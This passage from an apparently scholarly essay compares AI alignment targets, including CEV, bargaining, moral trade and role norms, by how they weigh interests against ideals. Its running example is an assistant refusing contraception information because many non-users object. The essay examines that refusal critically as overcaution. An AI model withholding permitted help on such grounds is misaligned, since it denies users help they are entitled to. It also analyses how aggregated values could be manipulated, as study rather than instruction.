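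A second reason is that large groups may be better than experts at finding the right answer. This reason applies to ideals too, since an ideal is a judgment that could be correct, but it depends on the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem being met. Steingrüber and Baum also object that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. They add that many people favour democratic methods precisely because they doubt that anyone can know whether moral questions have the objective answers the theorem requires.

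The reason they find most promising concerns coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to order meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong, the designers may be coercing the user through the assistant. Nobody can prove that the designers' view is correct, so something else has to justify the restriction, and a vote among those affected might do it. For this to favour democracy over experts, four things must be true:

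1. Designers can coerce users through an AI's constraints.
2. This coercion would be unjustified without some further support.
3. A democratic procedure can supply that support.
4. Experts have no other way to prevent or justify the coercion.

Each of these claims is open to doubt. A user who can easily buy meat elsewhere is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket, so the first claim holds only where people depend on the assistant. The third faces a regress, because any voting procedure rests on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some people may reject. And if people agree only on a few bland principles, these will not be enough to regulate an AI, and whoever fills in the rest imposes their values after all. One reply to the fourth is that governments could make sure that several assistants with different constraints are available. Experts could also use a rule for decisions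 under moral uncertainty, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true.

The argument from coercion applies to some ideals. The users who wanted help with a religious fast could invoke it if every assistant refused, because they couldn't live as they think right. The ninety can't invoke it, because the assistant doesn't stop them from doing anything when it answers other people. American judges draw the same distinction between a doctor's own conscience and her objection to other doctors' prescriptions.

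But the argument has a gap. It starts from the objection that some people restrict others without justification, and it ends with a vote for everyone affected. If the ninety count as affected, they can vote for the refusal and coerce the ten with democratic approval. The ten would be certain to lose, so a vote would help them little. Providing several assistants would help them more, and the ninety could still choose one that never mentions contraception.

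Steingrüber and Baum also think Schuster and Kilov were wrong to criticize RLHF and constitutional AI as undemocratic. They argue that these are techniques for putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public can choose the values. That is right in principle, but if a company collects ratings before deciding whose values it wants, its choice of raters determines whose values it uses.

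### Changing the total by changing the people

Seth Baum (2024), a different Baum from the one just mentioned, examines in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* how someone could rig any system that follows society's combined values. The system's designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. They can't ask society to make these decisions, because there is no combined view to consult until the decisions have been made. Anyone who wants a particular result can influence each of these decisions.

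In the contraception example, the ninety win by 180 to 80 when ideals count at full weight. Each small change below reverses that result without changing anyone's convictions.

| Decision | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | Leave out 51 of the objectors | 80 to 78 for answering |
| How to measure | Use milder wording, so that each objection registers as 0.8 units instead of 2 | 80 to 72 for answering |
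| How to combine | Give each user a district of their own and put all ninety objectors in one more, with one vote per district | 10 to 1 for answering |

People outside the company can change the inputs instead. Baum discusses propaganda, forced assimilation and voter suppression, and in an extreme case, he imagines a country that kills its rivals so that a powerful AI will count only the survivors. Some of the distortion has already happened. He argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nature and future generations, and that far more of them would be alive if others had not killed so many. A system that counts everyone now living would therefore treat values shaped by that violence as the will of humanity.

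Campaigns can create ideals more easily than most interests. A campaign can persuade a million people that an assistant should refuse certain questions, even if nothing else in their lives changes, but it can't give them all a medical need. If ideals have any weight above 0, enough new objectors can reverse the decision. This is a practical reason to exclude ideals, and it doesn't depend on any view about welfare.

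The risk of manipulation is not a decisive reason to discount ideals. If only interests count, a manipulator will try to change what counts as an interest or who has standing. Some attempts to change people's values are also welcome. Baum mentions teaching ethics, and treats the campaign for women's suffrage as a manipulation that improved the process. Telling good influence from bad requires an ethical standard that doesn't come from the aggregated values themselves. A developer who discounts all ideals because some come from propaganda also discounts those that people reached by listening to a good argument.

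### Debating principles first

One way to use both kinds of claim is to consider them at separate stages. The first stage is an open debate on general principles, such as how an assistant should treat private questions. Anyone may take part and offer their ideals as reasons to persuade others, but an ideal gets no extra weight because more people hold it. Later, when the AI company writes specific rules, the people whose interests a rule affects have priority in deciding it.

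Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar way to combine experts with the public. They divide the task into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict, and suggest that different groups could handle different steps. Under such a division, the ninety would help identify the reasons, and the ten would have priority when the company combined them into a rule about answering.

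Giving priority to affected people also corrects an imbalance. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is a matter of governance, and that we must ask for whom a system is aligned, how far, and with what trade-offs. An AI system may serve the developers and companies behind it while failing the people it affects. LaCroix notes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model. A stage reserved for them would give them a say they don't get from a general survey, where they are a small fraction of the sample.

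The main objection is that the first stage can decide cases meant for the second. If the open debate ends in a vote, the ninety could pass the principle that an assistant should not help with anything most people think wrong. That would decide the ten's case before they reach the second stage. Requiring principles to be general wouldn't help, because this one is general. The company would do better to let the ten challenge a principle when it is applied to them, and to require a justification that doesn't rest on how many people disapprove. That limit comes from political liberalism and doesn't follow from having two stages.

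People in the second stage may also decide on the basis of their ideals. Some of those with the most at stake are the people a rule is meant to restrain. For example, a farmer who keeps hens in cages has more to lose from a rule about cages than any shopper does. If affected people have priority and nobody represents the hens, the farmer will have the most influence over the rule.

Somebody therefore has to speak for those who can't take part, and the volunteers are usually people with strong ideals. The Aarhus Convention accepts such volunteers for the environment. Eugene Diamond asked the trial court to appoint him guardian of fetuses that survived abortion, and it refused. Later he tried to assert the constitutional rights of the unborn, and the U.S. Supreme Court said that only the state could act to protect that interest. His opponents would say that he was trying to impose an ideal,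 while he would say that he was representing someone with an interest. A procedure that handles ideals and interests in separate stages can't avoid that dispute, because the participants in the first stage have to decide who is entitled to be represented in the second.

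## What alignment targets do with ideals

Every procedure for hearing people's claims has to produce something the AI system can act on. Researchers have proposed several such alignment targets, often for systems far more powerful than a chatbot. Few of these proposals mention interests and ideals by name, but their rules still give ideals some weight. In several cases, that weight depends on a seemingly minor detail, such as what happens if nobody agrees.

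### Extrapolating what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI would similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

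The third condition gives ideals a role before values are aggregated. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would be horrified by it if he had less hatred, as he hopes to. People can also exclude desires they wouldn't want included in the extrapolation, much like the veto that Sobel would give people over their own concerns.

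Ideals count in full when the system combines people's volitions. Yudkowsky drew no line between what a person wants for herself and what she wants for the world, and he had two reasons not to. He thought programmers had no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and a programmer who halved the weight of ideals would be making a moral decision for the whole species. He also wanted the system to allow for moral growth. People once treated slavery as normal, and some present practice may be just as bad, but a system that ignored convictions about how others should be treated would have trouble identifying it.

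His rules for combining volitions favour some ideals over some interests. Agreement counts for more when people back their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", so a vegetarian who has thought hard about animals could outweigh several people who mildly enjoy meat. A strong and consistent preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. (Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing the essay. He came to see them as features of a pleasant future society, which the first version of the system need not contain.)

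The implications for the ten users and the ninety objectors are unclear. Objectors who are mistaken about how contraception works might withdraw their objections if they knew more. If 51 of the ninety did, plain addition would favour answering, but if none did, it would still favour refusing. The rule about prevention doesn't settle the case either, because the objectors want to prevent the answers and the users want to prevent a ban.

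So a lot depends on whether people would come to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that they would. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. If no objective facts settle these questions, nothing would lead them to the same answers. People would also disagree about how to extrapolate a person's values, such as how far she may drift from her present convictions before the resulting values are no longer hers.

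Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone would agree. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he said the system should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated volition that cohere and otherwise keep acceptable options open. That is sensible when the system can wait, but an assistant that has been asked a question must either answer or decline.

### When fanatics negotiate

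A later version deals with disagreement by negotiation. Each person's extrapolated self sends a delegate to an imaginary parliament, which votes once on what kind of AI to build. Although no lottery takes place, the delegates negotiate as if one would settle the vote, giving a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes a 1 per cent chance of winning. This is meant to protect minorities, because under ordinary voting a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

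Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the same pretence gives power to anyone whose ideal is terrible for other people. His example is a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They think this is right and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with rough numbers in a note reproduced in a comment on Cederborg's post. In his example, an ordinary person values a good future at 1 unit, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100, and 1 per cent of people want hell for everyone else.

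1. Without a deal, an ordinary person faces a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of hell. This is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to her.
2. An empty future is worth 0, so her delegate would rather give up everything good than face the lottery.
3. The fanatics can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not voting for hell.

If the fanatics' hell is worth −1,000 instead, the lottery is worth about −9, and the ordinary delegates will vote for a lesser punishment worth −5. A dreamer whose favourite future would leave other people with nothing, but wouldn't hurt them, lowers the value of the lottery only from 1 to 0.99. The ordinary delegates need to concede him almost nothing, because an ideal gains bargaining power in this parliament in proportion to the damage it would do.

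Readers replied that real fanatics are rare, and that people who now believe in eternal torment would probably stop believing in it on reflection. The second reply may well be true, but the first is weaker than it sounds, because a severe enough hell can outweigh the rarity of fanatics. If a fraction *p* of people are fanatics, the good future is worth 1 and hell is worth −*H*, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *pH*, which is negative whenever *H* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. With one fanatic in a million people, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as the good future is good. Whether that is possible depends on what a superintelligence could do to people, and Cederborg thinks it could do a great deal.

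He thinks the fault is that people have no real influence over which preferences about themselves the system adopts, because billions of others decide that. He proposes counting a preference about any person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

This removes the fanatics' threat, since their victims won't approve. It is also more precise than the exclusions that Dworkin and Harsanyi proposed. A mother's wish for her child's health still counts, though Dworkin's first rule would exclude it. A principled wish to see heretics punished is excluded even if it contains no malice, whereas Harsanyi's exclusion might miss it. The woman's wish to leave a distant forest standing still counts fully, because it isn't about any person.

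The contraception case is harder for Cederborg's remedy. The ten users would not approve of counting the ninety objections, so the remedy excludes them, except for any that express concern for the users' own good. Many religious objectors would say that theirs do. If 41 of the ninety qualify, their objections total 82 units and the assistant refuses. An objector could also say that his preference is about what a machine says, not about the users. Cederborg designed the remedy to protect against people who want others to suffer, and it is convincing for that purpose, but it gives much less protection against people who want to save others.

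In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg extends the objection to every system that does what a group wants, however it defines the group's will. The extension seems right for groups of billions, where one person has negligible influence. But people already live under governments of this kind and rely on rights as well as votes, and his rule works like one of those rights. Moret's proposal to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings would need a similar rule for animals, who can't approve or disapprove of anything.

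### What happens if nobody agrees

Negotiation can start from something other than a lottery. Economists call what would happen without a deal the "disagreement point". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain that no party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than the disagreement point, and that a party that would lose little if talks failed has the stronger position.

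The standard rule for choosing among the remaining deals is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For two parties of equal standing, that product is (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it would get without one.

In a hypothetical negotiation, the users and the objectors each bargain as one party over four options. Each party scores the options from 0 (worst) to 10.

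| Option | Users | Objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Answer adults who turn on a setting | 8 | 6 |
| Refuse, but name a clinic | 4 | 9 |
| Refuse outright | 0 | 10 |

The scores stay the same in every row of the next table, and only the disagreement point changes.

| If talks fail | Users get | Objectors get | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps answering everyone | 10 | 0 | Answer everyone |
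| The company tosses a coin between the extremes | 5 | 5 | The setting |
| The company withdraws the assistant | 0 | 8 | Name a clinic |
| The assistant keeps refusing | 0 | 10 | Refuse outright |

In the second row, the users gain 3 and the objectors gain 1 from the setting, and every other option leaves somebody worse off than the coin toss. In the third row, the objectors hardly mind losing the assistant, so they can reject the setting and insist on the clinic. All four results are possible without any change in people's values, so the choice of disagreement point determines the outcome.

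The disagreement point in a real negotiation is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose it when an AI system only simulates the negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who apply bargaining to one person unsure which moral theory is true, consider several candidates, including doing nothing, each party's worst outcome and the lottery that Cederborg criticized. They tentatively conclude that bargaining does worse overall than at least one version of the main alternative, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true.

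### What bargaining does well

The case for bargaining is that it finds compromises. In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, Lloyd (2024) argues that the two best-known ways of handling moral disagreement fail to select attractive compromises even when they are available. One follows the verdict of a "moral parliament" that votes on behalf of everyone's views. The other maximizes "socially expected choiceworthiness", which adds up how good each option is according to each view.

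An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how this can happen. Each side's favourite option is worth 1 to that side and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both.

- If 60 people are on the first side and 40 on the second, a majority vote picks the first side's favourite and leaves the 40 with nothing.
- Addition does better here, because the compromise is worth 70 in total and the favourite only 60. If the split is 80 to 20, though, the favourite is worth 80 and wins.
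- Bargaining, starting from a disagreement point worth 0 to both sides, picks the compromise at 60 to 40. At 80 to 20 it picks a mixture, in which the parties follow the compromise two times in three and the majority's favourite otherwise. The 20 still get about 0.47 each.

Bargaining also avoids the problem of finding a common unit for interests and ideals. If the objectors multiplied all their scores by a thousand, every product would grow by the same factor and the result would be the same, so people gain nothing by claiming to feel more strongly about everything. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that adding up utilities, by contrast, favours minorities with extreme views. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend bargaining for donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and want to split their money between charities.

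But because the rule uses only relative scores, it doesn't account for one party having more at stake. A user whose health depends on an answer and an objector who will soon forget the matter both score their best option 10 and their worst 0. Bargaining therefore gives ideals full weight only in the unusual sense that it doesn't compare them with anyone else's interests. The claims Scanlon calls urgent get no priority, and urgency can even weaken a party's position, since desperate people lose most when talks fail.

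A less harmful disagreement point does not fully solve Cederborg's problem either. Take the hundred people again, and let the disagreement point be doing nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. The one fanatic gains nothing from the good future, so the product of everyone's gains is zero, and the rule instead selects a deal in which he gains something. If all he wants is to see the others punished, which is worth −5 to each of them, the product is largest when the deal includes a 1 in 600 chance of that punishment. This is far better than certain punishment, but it is strange that a fanatic should be owed any chance of it. Bargaining needs a rule like Cederborg's about which preferences may count.

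A prompt in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has a language model simulate bargaining by listing everyone involved, listing the possible actions and then imagining how rational negotiators seeking mutual benefit would settle the matter. In the first step, the model decides whether the ninety count as involved. None of the steps specifies what happens if the negotiators fail to agree, so the model has to assume an outcome, and its assumption may vary from one run to the next.

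### A parliament of machines

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) proposes a parliament whose members are AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, not delegates representing people. A simple version would use three copies of the same language model, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes in moral duties that hold whatever the consequences), and one as a defender of common sense.

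Dale and Saad worry that philosophical arguments could persuade a powerful AI to abandon its values. Natural selection shaped many human values, and it favored having children rather than knowing moral truths. An AI that learned this might conclude that human values are unjustified and drop them. A single argument is unlikely to sway all three of the parliament's very different members, so the parliament acts only when agreement is high and otherwise does nothing. In a suggested test, the members read fabricated evidence that the human fear of early death has no moral basis. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament passes if at least one member votes against it.

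This parliament in effect treats ideals as evidence. They enter as the members' outlooks, and the number of people who hold an ideal makes no difference. Interests count only if some member's outlook gives them weight. The bias towards inaction is a good safeguard against murder, where doing nothing is clearly the safe choice, but it gives no guidance in the contraception case, because the result depends on what the designers count as doing nothing. If they count refusing as doing nothing, the members must agree before the assistant may answer, and a single traditionalist can block the answers. If they count answering as doing nothing, a single liberal can block the ban.

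### Trading across moral views

Parties can also make deals without anyone simulating them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to his cause. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible.

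A trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. If each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each thinks the two gifts together are worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

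Trade weights an ideal by how much its holder will give up for it, as equal budgets of points do, but with trade the person who gives way gets something in return. Suppose the assistant answers by default, and each of the ninety objectors values stopping the answers at 2 units. Each could give up 1 unit of something else to stop them, which raises 90 units, enough to give each of the ten users 9 units in place of an answer worth 8. If the assistant refuses by default, the users can't compensate the objectors, who would lose 180 units from the answers, because the users would gain only 80. The assistant refuses in both cases, but in the first the users agreed to it and are better off.

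Few people would welcome this market. The poorest users would sell for the least, and some of them would be selling information they need. Each objector would also be tempted to let the other 89 pay. Trade is most attractive when both sides could comfortably do without a deal, as Victoria and Paul could.

### Ideals without a limit

Trade matters more when resources are vast, because extra resources tend to serve interests and ideals differently. A person can only eat, live in or travel to so much, so beyond some point more resources hardly improve her life, but many ideals have no such point. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist will value a second galaxy as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this linear in resources.

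Adding up claims then becomes dangerous for interests. In a hypothetical case, a hundred people could live as well as possible on 10 units of resources, with a total welfare of 1,000. An ideal gains 1 unit of value from each of the universe's million units of resources, or a million in total.

- If the people keep their 10 units and the ideal gets the rest, the total is 1,000 + 999,990 = 1,000,990.
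- If the people get nothing and this somehow lets the ideal use everything 1 per cent more efficiently, the total is 1,010,000.

The second plan wins, so a tiny improvement for the ideal outweighs everything a hundred people have. To reverse this, the weight on ideals would have to be below about 1/10, or below about 1/100 in a universe ten times as large, so no fixed weight above zero would work at every scale.

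Under bargaining, both sides benefit from the fact that the people want only a hundred-thousandth of what the ideal's supporters want, because the supporters can concede all of it and lose very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want roughly the future that common sense would recommend, while a small group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the small group could have every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating them well, provided that doing so took few resources.

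Forethought's essay also describes where this stops working. Two views that are both linear in resources compete for every galaxy. They might settle on something that satisfies both, such as beings who are blissful and wise, but often no such thing exists. For example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but disagree about which god to worship, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. People may also not spend new wealth on their ideals. Billionaires could draw an estimated $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that.

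Two more limits seem at least as important. A bargain protects only people who have something to bargain with, so if the ideal's supporters already control everything, the hundred people depend on the supporters' kindness. Dividing resources satisfies ideals that need resources, but many ideals are about other people's conduct. Objectors who think nobody anywhere should use contraception would not be satisfied with a galaxy of their own, and neither would the vegetarian, who objects to slaughterhouses however far away they are.

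Making some interests non-negotiable protects them without relying on bargaining power. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, proposes aligning a powerful AI with a constitution instead of a final theory of the good. The constitution would guarantee a minimum level of welfare to every existing being that matters morally, and preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing. No ideal could outweigh an interest protected by this minimum, however many resources the ideal covers. This extends Sobel's exemption for basic needs to a larger scale, and it answers the swamping problem better than any weight could. It would protect the ten users only if the guaranteed minimum includes information about contraception.

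### Norms for a role

The targets described so far all combine people's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects that approach, including the assumption, borrowed from economics and decision theory, that a ranking of options can represent what people value. It instead recommends aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant. The people concerned would negotiate these standards and could accept them despite their different values. The standards would promote mutual benefit and limit the harm that one person's use of a system does to others.

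Human professions work roughly this way. A librarian asked for a book on contraception lends it without estimating how many residents disapprove, because the residents have already settled, in general terms, what the job involves. Ideals can influence the standards for a role but get no weight in individual requests. A general-purpose assistant would presumably answer the ten users, though a church's assistant might not.

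That answer is attractive and fits Gabriel and Keeling's idea of principles that a fair process produces. But the same problem returns when people negotiate the role. The ninety will want a standard under which a good assistant doesn't discuss contraception, so the negotiators will need a disagreement point, a vote or a limit on what counts as a reason. Existing roles such as librarian help because people have long argued about what they involve, but there is no agreed picture of what an AI assistant is for.

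### What developers tell their models

The companies' documents come closest to this last approach. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should respect users' choices about matters that are theirs to decide. On questions such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default explain the arguments fairly and not volunteer an opinion. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should likewise describe the significant views on a contested moral question and avoid lecturing people, though it need not pretend to be neutral about slavery or genocide.

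Neither company assigns weights to interests and ideals, but both fairly clearly treat them differently. Possible harm to other people's interests can justify a refusal. A user's ideals about her own life count as part of what she wants help with, so she can get help planning her fast. The assistant treats contested ideals about what strangers do as views to describe. The ten users would get their answers, and anyone who asked whether contraception is wrong would hear both the ninety's case and the case against it. A business that builds on these models can also narrow what they discuss, so a church could have its own version.

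This resembles political liberalism, except that a company takes the place of the citizens. Much depends on what a model's trainers count as harm. If they think that cages harm hens, an AI assistant helping a shopper may raise the subject. If they don't, the shopper's objection to cages is treated as one more contested view. A critic in the discussion of Cederborg's post also describes Claude's constitution as a long list of special cases, some of them contradictory, and doubts that such a list could guide a superintelligence. A list that leaves room for judgment may be an advantage for a chatbot.

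In the following table, the last column assumes that all ninety objectors keep their convictions.

| Target | Interests | Ideals | Main failure | Contraception example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Count in full, after correction | Count in full, and also filter each person's own wishes | People may not converge | Refuses if the system adds claims up |
| Parliament with a lottery | Count in full | Count in full, and gain power from the harm they threaten | Fanatics can extort concessions | A deal close to refusal |
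| Cederborg's rule added | Count in full | Those about a person need her approval or must express concern for her | Lets in well-meant interference | Answers, unless 41 or more object out of concern |
| Nash bargaining | Count relative to each party's own range | The same | The disagreement point decides | Any of the four options |
| Dale and Saad's parliament | Count if a member's outlook includes them | Count as outlooks, whatever their popularity | Someone must define inaction | Depends on the default |
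| Moral trade | Count for what people will pay | The same | Favours those who can afford to refuse | Refuses, with payment if answering is the default |
| Welfare floor | Protected up to the floor | Open to debate above it | Someone must set the floor | Answers if the floor includes such information |
| Role norms | Shape the role | Shape the role, with no weight in single cases | People must first agree on the role | Probably answers |
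| Developers' documents | Enter as help for users and harm to others | Served in the user's own life, otherwise described | The company defines harm | Answers by default |
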